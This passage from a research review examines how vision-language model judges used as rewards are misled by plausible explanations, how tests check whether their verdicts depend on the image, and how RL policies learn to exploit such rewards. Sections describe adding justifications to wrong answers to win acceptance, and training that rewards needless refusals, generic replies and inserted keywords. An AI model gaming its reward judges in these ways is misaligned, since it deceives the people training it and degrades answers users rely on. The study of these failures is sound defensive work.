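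With a plain justification, the average judge accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers, but also 9 more of the 84 correct ones. Overall accuracy therefore fell only slightly, from 58.3 per cent to between 56.4 and 56.7 per cent, depending on the type of explanation. A developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the increase in accepted answers.

Plain justifications had the largest effect on the hallucination-prone questions, where the rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 20.9 points, from 50.9 to 30.0 per cent. It fell by 9.4 points for medical images and 8.2 for charts. The published percentages imply that the hallucination group contains only 30 wrong answers, so part of this difference could be chance.

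Open judges were more affected than proprietary ones. The rate at which open judges rejected wrong answers fell by about 20 percentage points on average, and for InternVL3.5-8B, adding a plain justification lowered it from 41.7 to 10.4 per cent.

### Separating the bar from the ability

Fewer rejections could mean that the judges became worse at recognising wrong answers or more willing to accept any answer. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. Heeger's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with a radiologist who examines a scan for a tumour. Radiologists can differ both in how well they recognise tumours and in how much evidence they require before reporting one. A radiologist who reports every suspicious shadow will miss few tumours but alarm many healthy patients.

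Signal detection theory assumes that a judge forms an overall impression of how correct each answer is, and that a single number can represent this impression. Correct answers get higher numbers on average than incorrect ones, but the two groups overlap. The judge accepts an answer if its number is above a threshold. Discriminability, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two groups' averages. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Both are measured in standard deviations, and the simplest form of the theory assumes that the two groups have the same standard deviation.

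Write CRR for the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, IRR for the share of correct answers that it rejects, and Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Then

CRR = Φ(c + d'/2)

IRR = Φ(c − d'/2)

If z is the inverse of Φ, solving for the two unknowns gives

d' = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

c = ½ · [ z(CRR) + z(IRR) ]

Cai and colleagues cite Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999) for this method. When c is 0, the judge makes both kinds of error equally often. When c is negative, the judge is lenient and accepts wrong answers more often than it rejects correct ones.

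The average rates without an explanation give

z(0.424) = −0.192 and z(0.233) = −0.729, so d' = 0.54 and c = −0.46

With a plain justification they give

z(0.297) = −0.533 and z(0.126) = −1.146, so d' = 0.61 and c = −0.84

When an explanation was added, the judges' threshold for accepting an answer, already low, fell by another 0.38, while their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones (d') rose slightly. With d' unchanged at 0.54, the lower threshold alone would have led them to reject 28 per cent of wrong answers and 13 per cent of correct ones, close to the actual 29.7 and 12.6 per cent.

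These figures are approximate because z is nonlinear, so the result for averaged rates differs from the average of the judges' individual results. The next table gives both.

| Explanation | d' from average rates | c from average rates | Mean change in d' per judge | Mean change in c per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | −0.46 | | |
| Plain justification | 0.61 | −0.84 | +0.04 | −0.39 |
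| Chain of thought | 0.63 | −0.88 | +0.09 | −0.45 |
| Persuasive | 0.62 | −0.84 | +0.06 | −0.39 |
| Filler | 0.56 | −0.39 | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Mismatched | 0.56 | +0.38 | +0.05 | +0.95 |

Plain justifications clearly lower the judge's bar, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.50 to −0.29 for the change in c. Their effect on d' is less certain. The interval for that change runs from −0.16 to +0.26, which includes zero but also changes that would be large relative to the starting value of about 0.5. On the hallucination-prone questions, the average rates suggest that d' fell from 0.86 to 0.71, but this is uncertain because there are so few answers.

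A lower bar could also mean that a plausible explanation makes every answer look more correct by the same amount, rather than that the judge has become more lenient. Both would change the rejection rates in exactly the same way, but they have different consequences when a judge compares answers.

### Filler and mismatched explanations

Filler slightly raised the bar, so the mere presence of more text doesn't explain plausibility capture. The explanation has to support the particular answer.

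Mismatched explanations had the largest effect. The judges rejected more than half of the correct answers when the explanation belonged to another question. They had been asked only about the final answer, so they should have ignored the explanation, but they seem to have judged how well it fitted the answer. A judge can check this fit without the image. An explanation written to support a wrong answer passes the check, which may be why it is so effective at getting that answer accepted.

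An explanation can also make a judge stricter. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. The recommendations came with increasingly detailed accounts of how the assistant had supposedly verified them. The models caught at least 99 per cent of the wrong recommendations at every level of detail. But when the reviews did not name the restaurants they described, the models rejected 39 per cent of correct recommendations without an account and 60 per cent with a detailed one. Discriminability was 2.4 and 2.7 respectively, several times higher than in JUPE.

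The text always contained the evidence against each wrong recommendation, and the instructions warned that the assistant was sometimes wrong. A longer explanation may give a judge more to question if the judge can check the claims, but the judge may rely on the explanation when it can't check them, as with a detail it cannot make out in an image. This is a conjecture, because the two studies also differ in their models and instructions.

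JUPE's easy questions provide some support for the idea that judges are harder to mislead when they know the answer. The judges themselves answered 93.2 per cent of these questions correctly. Persuasive explanations lowered their rejection rate for wrong answers from 84 to 77 per cent, about half the fall on the main set. But knowing the answer did not fully protect them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every easy question correctly, yet its rejection rate for wrong answers still fell by 6.2 percentage points.

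### The two judges that resisted

On the main set, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected wrong answers more often when the answers came with plausible explanations. With a plain justification, the rejection rate rose from 61.5 to 67.7 per cent for Gemini and from 28.1 to 38.5 per cent for Luna.

Gemini's bar rose by 0.11 or 0.12 with every kind of plausible explanation and with filler, so the content made little difference. Gemini was the best of the 14 judges at telling correct answers from wrong ones. It was also the only one whose minimum reasoning setting was "low". The other Gemini models ran at "minimal" and the GPT models at "none", so the extra reasoning may partly explain its resistance.

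Without explanations, Luna could hardly tell correct answers from wrong ones, with a d' of about 0.17. A plain justification raised d' to 0.67, but filler also raised it, by 0.29, so the gain did not come only from useful information in the explanations. On a separate set of 120 questions about objects in everyday photographs, the share of wrong answers that Luna rejected fell from 75.0 to 70.8 per cent with a plain justification.

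On that set, plain justifications lowered the rate at which 12 judges rejected wrong answers from 73.0 to 57.5 per cent. Cai and colleagues then tested visual support by drawing a red box around the object that the answer named, even when it was the wrong object. The rate fell to 50.3 per cent, although the box showed only that the object existed, not that it answered the question.

### Degraded and blank images

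If judges rely on explanations because they get too little information from the image, a worse image should increase the explanations' effect. Cai and colleagues tested nine judges on heavily compressed images and on images with added random noise.

| Image | Wrong answers rejected, no explanation | Wrong answers rejected, plain justification | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.9% | 25.2% | 15.7 points |
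| Compressed | 44.4% | 26.2% | 18.2 points |
| Noisy | 42.5% | 24.4% | 18.1 points |

Explanations had only a slightly larger effect when the images were degraded. But without explanations, the judges separated correct from wrong answers about as well on the degraded images as on the originals. The damage was apparently too mild to hide what they needed, so this test provides little evidence about how explanations affect judges that cannot see the relevant detail.

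The results with blank images are more informative, because the judges should have had no basis for accepting an explanation's claims about what the image showed. Across 11 judges, adding a plain justification lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers from 59.9 to 37.1 per cent when the image was blank. The drop was 22.8 percentage points, compared with 16.9 for the original images.

### Caution prompts and solve-first judging

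Cai and colleagues tested five remedies on ten judges. Each remedy added one sentence to the instructions. The figures are for persuasive explanations, and c is again calculated from the average rates.

| Instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation, usual instructions | 40.2% | 22.5% | −0.50 |
| Explanation, usual instructions | 24.4% | 11.3% | −0.95 |
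| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% | −0.79 |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% | −0.86 |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% | −0.93 |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% | −0.94 |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% | −0.94 |

Asking the judges to be cautious undid about a third of the shift in their threshold, and asking them to solve the question first undid about a fifth. Warnings had almost no effect. Discriminability stayed between 0.49 and 0.55 in every row, so none of the remedies made the judges much better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

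Two small Gemma models account for about three quarters of the gain from the cautionary instruction. With it, Gemma 3-12B rejected 48.5 per cent of wrong answers, up from 25.8 per cent and slightly above its rate without any explanation, but it also rejected 24.8 per cent of correct answers, up from 9.8 per cent. The same instruction lowered InternVL3.5-8B's rejection of wrong answers by one percentage point. A developer would therefore have to test the instruction on the judge they plan to use.

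The test of solve-first judging was also weak. The instructions still limited the judge's output to its verdict, so it could not write down its own answer. A better test would ask for the judge's answer in a separate request, before providing the explanation.

In another experiment, Cai and colleagues had six open judges reason in writing before giving a verdict. With ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 100, a plain justification raised the average rating of wrong answers by 11.5 points, compared with 14.1 without the reasoning. But the reasoning also raised the average rating of unexplained wrong answers from 55.5 to 61.9, so wrong answers with a justification ended up with higher ratings than they received without the reasoning.

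### A reward from comparing answers

JUPE's judges assessed one answer at a time. A judge comparing two answers only has to decide which seems more correct, so its strictness should not matter. If explanations merely make judges more lenient, their effect should therefore disappear in comparisons. But if explanations make an answer look more correct, the effect should remain unless both answers have equally plausible explanations.

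Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. With a d' of 0.54, a judge that compares a correct and a wrong answer picks the correct one with probability Φ(0.54/√2), or 65 per cent. If a plain justification adds 0.38 to an answer's apparent correctness, the amount by which the judge's threshold for accepting an answer seemed to fall, accuracy drops to 54 per cent when only the wrong answer has a justification and rises to 74 per cent when only the correct answer has one.

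Tests on text answers suggest that adding support to only one answer can strongly affect a judge's verdict. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers that a judge had rejected to make them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge then changed its preference in about 35 per cent of direct comparisons, but in only 9 per cent of cases when it scored the answers separately. In another test, answers of equal quality tied at least 85 per cent of the time when scored separately but less than 8 per cent of the time when compared directly, so a forced choice can turn a slight difference in tone into a full preference label.

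Developers who build preference pairs could therefore remove the explanations from both answers before the judge compares them, at least when only the final answer matters.

### A reward for each answer alone

Suppose instead that an answer earns 1 point if the judge accepts it and 0 if not. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with such a reward. In their model, the direction of learning depends on how much more often the judge accepts correct answers than wrong ones, which equals CRR − IRR. After GRPO's normalisation, the average advantage of correct answers over wrong ones is

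(CRR − IRR) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In JUPE, the difference in acceptance falls from 19.1 to 17.1 points when every answer has a plain justification. But if half the answers are correct, σ falls too, and the normalised advantage barely changes, from 0.41 to 0.42. A lower bar that applies to every answer would hardly slow learning at all.

The problem arises when only some answers have explanations. The table shows acceptance rates calculated from the average rejection rates. These acceptance rates are also the expected rewards.

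| Answer | No explanation | Plain justification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 57.6% | 70.3% |
| Correct | 76.7% | 87.4% |

If a policy gives a wrong answer without an explanation, correcting the answer would raise the expected reward by 19.1 points, while adding a justification for the wrong answer would raise it by 12.7. When the policy cannot read the image well enough to correct the answer, adding a justification is the easier way to increase the reward.

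This makes the errors more dangerous than random ones. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, whereas wrongly accepted answers that the policy can learn to produce may halt improvement or cause collapse. The gain from adding explanations would shrink once every answer had one, unless some worked better than others. In JUPE, persuasive rewriting was on average no more effective than a plain justification, but nobody had optimised the explanations against a particular judge.

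JUPE may also understate the effect of an explanation in training, where the judge usually receives the explanation and the answer as one text. When Cai and colleagues merged the two for the six open judges, a plain justification raised the average rating of wrong answers by 22.7 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 14.1 when they were separate. The average rating of correct answers rose by 18.5 points when merged and 14.8 when separate, so the merged explanation helped wrong answers more than correct ones.

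## Testing whether a verdict depends on the image

JUPE kept the image fixed and varied the text. In October 2026, Khanbayov and Kurban instead used a procedure called GroundJudge, which keeps a written answer fixed and edits the image so that the answer's false claim becomes true.

In the park example, the edit would put the invented name on the bench. The answer that gives this name would then be correct, so a judge that uses the image should accept it for the edited photograph after rejecting it for the original.

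### The verdict grounding score

GroundJudge starts with a correct line of reasoning about an image and changes one visual claim in it. For example, the altered answer might give a bar in a chart the value 60 when the bar shows 40. The edited chart then shows the bar at 60. The judge scores the altered answer with the original chart, with the edited chart and with a re-encoded copy of the original, which looks the same but differs slightly as a file. A threshold turns each score into a verdict. Then

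verdict grounding score = F − N

where F is the share of verdicts that change under the truth-flipping edit and N the share that change under the re-encoding. Subtracting N removes changes that any alteration of the file would cause. A judge that never uses the image scores 0, and one that is always right scores 1.

Edits can also leave visible traces, and a judge might react to these instead of the new content. To check this, Khanbayov and Kurban replaced the re-encoding with an edit made by the same tool to an irrelevant part of the image. Across eight judges, the grounding score changed by only 0.025 on average.

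### A judge that looks but misses the edit

A judge may score low because it does not use the image or because it cannot detect the edit, such as the new lettering on the bench. Its verdict stays the same in both cases. Khanbayov and Kurban call this problem the perceptibility confound and prove that F cannot exceed the share of edits that change the judge's reading of the image.

A second measure, grounded-error detection (GEDR), is meant to separate the two explanations. The judge scores the correct answer and the altered one, both with the unedited image. GEDR is the share of items on which the correct answer scores higher. Because the image is unedited, the judge cannot fail by missing a change to the image.

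Write p₁ for the share of original images in which the judge reads the relevant detail correctly, and p₂ for the same share of edited images. The two measures are connected as follows:

1. With the original image, the correct answer scores higher exactly when the judge reads the detail correctly. If it misreads the bar as 50, neither answer matches and they tie. So GEDR = p₁.
2. The altered answer never matches the judge's reading of the original image. It matches the reading of the edited image when the judge reads that image correctly. So the verdict changes in a share p₂ of cases, and F = p₂.
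3. The grounding score is F − N, so F equals the grounding score plus N. Subtracting this from GEDR gives

p₁ − p₂ = (GEDR − grounding score) − N

The left-hand side is the loss of reading accuracy caused by the edit. Suppose a judge correctly reads 70 of 100 original charts and 50 of the edited ones, and changes its verdict on 4 re-encoded copies. Its GEDR is 0.70 and its grounding score is 0.46, so the formula gives (0.70 − 0.46) − 0.04 = 0.20, which matches the drop in accuracy from 0.70 to 0.50.

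The next table shows the results that some imaginary judges would get.

| Judge | Grounding score | GEDR | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reads and judges correctly | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives every answer the same score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads originals but misses every edit | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives random scores | 0 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Always gives the opposite of the right verdict | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The grounding score alone cannot distinguish the second, third and fourth judges, and it gives the fourth a perfect score. GEDR shows that the third judge reads images. Guessing can produce a GEDR of one half, so only a higher value is evidence that a judge uses the image.

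### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the judge forms a single reading of the relevant detail, and that the image affects the verdict only through whether this reading agrees with the answer. Response anchoring violates the first assumption. When a judge adjusts its count of the particles in a flask to fit the answer, its reading depends on which answer it is scoring.

A second assumption is that the judge never misreads the original image as showing the false value. This is reasonable for a bar that could have many heights, but it fails for a detail with only two possible values, where every misreading produces the false one. Suppose a judge reads such a detail correctly in 70 per cent of original images and, independently, in 70 per cent of edited ones. Its verdict changes in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of cases. If N is 0, the formula gives a loss of 0.12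 when there was none. Two of the four datasets in the audit, HallusionBench and MathVista, have this problem.

The correct and altered answers must also be equally plausible as text, and the judge must score them by the same rule. On MathVista, three of four judges scored correct answers about 7 to 9 out of 10 when they ended in "yes", but only about 3 to 5 when they ended in "no".

A text-only shortcut can easily enter even a test designed to exclude one, as happened with ScienceQA. The images are maps of the United States with one state highlighted, and the task is to name its capital. At first the answers included the state's name, so judges could spot a wrong capital from their knowledge of geography. Removing the name from the answers did not help, because it was also in the question. Once it was removed from both, the false capital was usually missing from the multiple-choice options,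 so judges could again spot it without the image. Khanbayov and Kurban noticed these faults because judges without the image detected almost every error. Fixing the last fault reduced the dataset from 48 questions to 22. Judges without the image then scored between 0.36 and 0.64, so some leakage may remain.

### Results for nine judges

The audit used 100 items from ChartQA, 104 from HallusionBench, 16 from MathVista and 22 from ScienceQA. VisualPRM-8B is a reward model trained to score individual reasoning steps, and the other models are general VLMs. The last column applies the formula to ChartQA, the only large dataset in the audit without the two-value problem.

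| Judge | Grounding score, average | GEDR, average | Grounding score, ChartQA | GEDR, ChartQA | p₁ − p₂, ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.48 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
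| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | −0.01 | 0.48 | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Gemini-3.5-Flash, the newest judge, had the highest average on both measures. But the averages weight each dataset equally, so the 22 ScienceQA questions count as much as the 104 HallusionBench items. GPT-4o's grounding score was 0.95 on ScienceQA but 0.27 on ChartQA.

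The typical judge probably misses fewer edits than Khanbayov and Kurban suggest. They report a median loss of 0.31 across ChartQA and HallusionBench, and conclude that the typical judge acts on barely half of the edits it could otherwise read. But the formula does not hold for HallusionBench, and the median loss on ChartQA alone is 0.15.

The grounding score was no higher than GEDR in 35 of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset, the exception being Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the 16 MathVista items. The researchers had noticed this pattern before they explained it, so they also recorded a prediction for Qwen3-VL-8B, a judge they had not yet tested. The prediction held on all four datasets. But the judge's scores on ChartQA were 0.04 and 0.21, so there is little reason to think its verdicts there depended on the image.

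Part of the gap between the two measures may arise because GEDR can register a difference between two scores on the same side of the threshold, whereas the grounding score counts only changes that cross it. Khanbayov and Kurban also define a version of the grounding score without a threshold, and results for it would show how much of the gap remains.

The team had planned to include GQA, a dataset of everyday photographs, but left it out because human reviewers accepted only 70 per cent of the edits after seven rounds of corrections, below the required 95 per cent. Some recoloured objects looked unchanged, and in some scenes a second, unedited object of the same kind made the answer unclear. The audit therefore provides better evidence about charts than about the photographs that most hallucination tests use.

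### A false alarm that depends on the threshold

If a developer rejected every judge with a grounding score below 0.20, they would reject a judge whose GEDR was above one half in six of the 36 combinations. Khanbayov and Kurban count all six as false alarms, but in four of them GEDR was between 0.51 and 0.58, close enough to one half that chance could explain the difference. The two stronger cases are Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HallusionBench, with a grounding score of 0.19 and a GEDR of 0.71, and Llama-3.2-Vision on ScienceQA, with a grounding score of 0.00 and a GEDR of 1.00.

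Llama scored the correct answer higher on all 22 ScienceQA questions, yet none of its verdicts followed the edit. Its N was also 0, so the formula gives

(1.00 − 0.00) − 0.00 = 1.00

It is hard to believe that Llama read every original map correctly and no edited one, as the result literally implies, because the edit only highlights a different state. Khanbayov and Kurban attribute the result to the threshold instead. Llama's average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 under the edit, but this almost never changed the verdict. The drop is puzzling, since the edit makes the altered answer true and should have raised its score.

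Llama's verdicts also stayed the same on all 22 questions when the image was blank or belonged to another question. A developer who uses only these accept-or-reject verdicts as rewards therefore has reason to worry, but one who uses the scores to compare answers could still benefit from the information Llama gets from the image.

The sample is small, but the GEDR of 1.00 is unlikely to be due to chance. A judge with a rate of 0.64, the highest without an image, would get all 22 comparisons right less than once in 10,000 attempts. The published interval for the grounding score runs from 0.00 to 0.00 only because resampling 22 identical results always gives the same result. The true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as 15 per cent.

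Neither measure predicted how well a judge would select answers. When judges chose among several answers to ChartQA questions, VisualPRM-8B picked a wrong one 42 per cent of the time, despite having the second-highest average grounding score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored low on both measures but picked a wrong answer only about a tenth of the time. The comparison covered eight judges, so it could have missed a moderate relationship. Even so, a developer who needs a judge for best-of-N selection should test it on that task.

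### Why a verdict may not follow an edit

A judge may fail to perceive an edit, or perceive it and give it too little weight. GroundJudge counts both as missed edits, and there is evidence for each in research on VLMs. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered familiar subjects, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. Leading VLMs counted correctly only 17 per cent of the time on average. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, which suggests that the background had prompted the models to give the usual number instead of counting.

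In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested ten VLMs on images such as a blue banana. A simple classifier could recover the colour from the models' early layers almost equally well whether they answered "blue" or "yellow". The models had encoded the colour, but the expectation that bananas are yellow sometimes overrode it.

An experiment with swapped images also shows that a model can overlook a change it is able to see. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, let a model reason about one image, replaced it with a similar image that had a different answer, and added a sentence in the model's voice saying it would check the image again. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 88.8 per cent of the questions correctly when it received only the second image, but 34.1 per cent after the swap. When the user asked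 the model to look again in a separate message, accuracy returned to 85.4 per cent.

GroundJudge presents each image in a new request, so the judge's earlier reasoning cannot influence its verdict. A judge that relies on the written answer could still fail by accepting the false claim about the original image. It would accept the claim again after the edit, so its verdict would not change. Its low grounding score would then come from a mistake about the original image, not from misreading the edited one.

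Khanbayov and Kurban also varied the size of the edits on 511 ChartQA charts. If judges missed edits because the changes were hard to see, larger changes should have altered more verdicts. They did not for three of the four judges, and the increase for the fourth was tiny. Poor visibility is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the threshold could have hidden an effect.

### Verdicts that change when they should not

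A judge can also have the opposite fault and respond to an image that is irrelevant to its task. In *It's Not What the Image Shows* (September 2026), Omar, Jabarin and colleagues tested thirteen VLMs on 200 sentences containing phrases such as "hit the sack". They instructed the models to label each phrase on a four-step scale from fully figurative to fully literal, using only the sentence and ignoring any image.

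Each sentence appeared without an image, with an image of the meaning it used, and with an image of the opposite meaning. Adding an image that matched the sentence changed 20.5 per cent of the labels, and adding one that did not match changed 19.4 per cent. Any alteration to the input would be expected to change some labels, so as a control the researchers kept the image and deleted the instruction to ignore it. This changed 11.6 per cent of the labels.

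When the two images led to different labels, only 37 per cent of the differences matched the meanings shown. Agreement with human labels stayed about the same, at 54.4 per cent without an image, 53.7 with a matching one and 54.7 with a misleading one. The image made some labels right and others wrong, and these changes largely cancelled out, as they can in the image reliance score.

The size of the effect varied widely between models. A matching image changed 42.2 per cent of Qwen2-VL-7B's labels but 10.0 per cent of GPT-5.2's, only slightly more than the 7.7 per cent in GPT-5.2's control. Every image depicted one of the phrase's meanings, so the study did not test whether an unrelated picture would have the same effect. The models were also labelling sentences, and judges that compare answers about images may behave differently.

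This kind of test can show that a judge is unstable, but a judge that ignored its input would pass it. Omar and colleagues acknowledge this. They did not test whether the models changed their labels when the sentence's meaning changed.

### Testing stability and sensitivity together

Lee and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same judges. They replaced the image with an unrelated one, which should lower the score, and added an unrelated image to a task that needed only text, which should not change it. In both columns, 1 is the best possible result.

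| Judge | Score falls when the image is wrong | Score stays when the image is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, without reasoning | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.16 | 0.97 |

GPT-4.1 mini was among the most stable judges and also the least sensitive to a wrong image, so its stability does not show that it is reliable. Only Gemini 3 Pro did well on both tests in this table. However, replacing the whole image is an easier test than GroundJudge's. A judge that notices when an answer about a park does not fit a picture of a kitchen may still miss an invented inscription.

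A blank image is even less informative if the test records only whether the verdict changes. In GroundJudge, the four proprietary judges changed 77 per cent of their verdicts when the image was blank, but only 57 per cent when it came from another question, so they seem to have reacted partly to the missing picture. A blank image can be more informative when the test measures how well judges separate correct answers from wrong ones, as in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*.

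Zhang, Wang and colleagues built both requirements into one benchmark, GridWM-Judge, in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (November 2026). The judge sees pictures of an agent moving through a simple grid world and decides whether the agent completed its task. For each successful run, the researchers changed something in the world and repeated the same actions, so that the agent failed. The judge should accept the original run and reject the altered one, and its verdict should not depend on how the pictures are arranged.

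In one test, GPT-5.4 always gave the same verdict for both arrangements of the pictures, but it accepted only 6 per cent of the successful runs. In a larger test, GPT-5.4 judged both runs correctly in 32 per cent of 432 pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 9 per cent.

Because a simulator produced the runs, Zhang and colleagues could also give the judge the exact state of the simulated world as data instead of pictures. On 98 pairs, this raised the share that GPT-5.4 judged correctly from 47 to 77 per cent. Reading the pictures was therefore a large part of its difficulty, but it still misjudged nearly a quarter of the pairs from the data alone.

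## What reinforcement learning does with rewards that cannot check the image

GroundJudge and similar tests measure a scorer on its own. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, published by Yao, Wang and colleagues in July 2026, examines what happens when a policy trains on a faulty score. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters under rewards of increasing quality, then had a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, grade the answers.

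Fixed rules or a VLM calculate all of these rewards. None comes from a model of human preferences, so Yao and colleagues avoid the term RLHF. They expect RLHF to have the same problem, because a reward learned from people also only approximates what people want. They did not test this, but the prediction fits LLaVA-RLHF, whose ratings rose without any fall in hallucination.

### A reward that checks only for refusals

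In the main experiment, the policy receives an image and a request. It should answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward, called outcome-only, knows whether the request is risky but uses neither the image nor a reference answer. It looks for phrases such as "I cannot" and gives these points:

| Request | Refusal | Any other response |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
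| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

Without ambiguous requests, a policy that always recognised risk would earn the most by refusing only the risky ones. A policy that is unsure has a reason to refuse too often. If p is the probability that a request is risky, then on average

refusing earns 3p − 1.5(1 − p) = 4.5p − 1.5

answering earns −3p + 1.5(1 − p) = 1.5 − 4.5p

Refusing therefore brings a higher reward than answering when p exceeds one third. In the training set without ambiguous requests, 234 of 649 requests (36 per cent) were risky, so a policy that ignored both the image and the request would get more reward by refusing everything than by answering everything.

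The reward also does not distinguish good answers from useless ones. It subtracts 0.01 points for each word and adds 0.1 points if the response is longer than five words. A correct 100-word answer to a harmless question therefore scores 0.6 points, while a vague 10-word reply scores 1.5.

A better reward, called answer-aware, gives less weight to refusals and adds up to 3 points for using words from a reference answer, but it still does not use the image.

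### Failures that training rewarded

Yao and colleagues compared each trained model with the version from before reinforcement learning, which they had fine-tuned on 2,439 example answers. They define two rates:

reward hacking rate = answers graded as hacking ÷ all answers after training

newly rewarded failure rate = the same share, but only among answers that earn a higher reward than the earlier model's answer to the same request

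The grader counts an answer as hacking if, for example, it refuses without need or gives a generic reply that ignores the image.

Comparing the two rates helps to show where the failures come from. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are hacking, and the reward rose for 60 answers, 30 of which are hacking. The newly rewarded failure rate is then 50 per cent, compared with 25 per cent among the other 40 answers. One would expect this if training had taught the policy to fail in ways that raise its reward. If the failures were instead left over from the earlier model, their rewards would mostly have stayed the same. Few of them would be among the answers whose reward rose, so the newly rewarded failure rate would be below 40 per cent.

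The newly rewarded failure rate was the higher of the two rates for the 2B and 32B models, under both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward. Yao and colleagues conclude that training creates new failures. The two rates alone do not quite prove this, because the earlier answer may also have been a failure, and training may only have raised its reward. The grader's direct comparison of the two answers provides most of the missing evidence. Under the outcome-only reward, the 2B model's reward rose during training while the quality of its answers fell by an average of 0.98 points on a ten-point scale.

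The table shows the reward hacking rate on 320 unambiguous test requests. The last column is for an answer-aware reward with an added keyword check for visual evidence.

| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | With keyword check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, but even at 32B, training with the outcome-only reward left 54.9 per cent of answers worse than before, three times the share that counted as hacking. The penalty per word may be one reason, since it favours short answers that are unhelpful without being refusals. Any drop in the grader's score, however small, also counted as "worse". The grader's instructions identified which answer came from the trained model, which could have influenced its scores.

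Average quality rose at every model size with the answer-aware reward, but 26.4 per cent of the 32B model's answers and 41.7 per cent of the 8B model's became worse.

On questions about charts, a reward for correct format alone rose to 4.7 times its starting value during training, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its starting value. The 4.7 figure depends on how low the reward was at the start, but accuracy also rose by only 0.17 for each point of reward, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for rewards that checked the answer. In a separate stress test, which gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and took a point off for most other responses, 45 to 68 per cent of answers were reward hacking, depending on the algorithm and model size.

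### Keyword checks and VLM checks of visual evidence

A policy can earn the answer-aware reward without describing the image correctly, so an obvious improvement is to reward visual evidence as well. Yao and colleagues had a large VLM list what each training image showed, including objects, people, attributes and actions. The lists had 19 entries on average. The new reward adds a bonus and subtracts a penalty:

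bonus = 0.75 · √(share of the list that the answer mentions)

penalty = 1.6 · (share of the answer's content words found in neither the list nor the reference answer)

Because of the square root, mentioning one of 19 entries earns 0.17 points and mentioning four earns 0.34, so naming a few objects is an easy way to gain reward.

This check compares words instead of claims. If the list for a photograph includes a red car and a blue bench, an answer that describes a blue car and a red bench gets full credit, while a correct answer that calls the car an "automobile" loses points.

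The keyword check increased hacking at all four sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. With 320 test requests, that is only about 7 to 11 answers per model. Any one of these increases could be chance, but the agreement across sizes makes the result more convincing. When the training and test data also included ambiguous requests, the 2B model's hacking rate rose by 6.1 points, from 30.6 to 36.7 per cent.

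Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to answers that mention objects from the image without really using them. Their measurements do not test this directly. The grader's definition of hacking covers refusals and generic replies but does not mention invented or irrelevant objects. Counting the listed words in answers before and after training would show whether the policy had learned to insert them.

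For charts, a VLM replaced the keyword check. It received the image, question and answer, and judged whether the answer's main claims were grounded. Adding this judgement to the answer-aware reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent.

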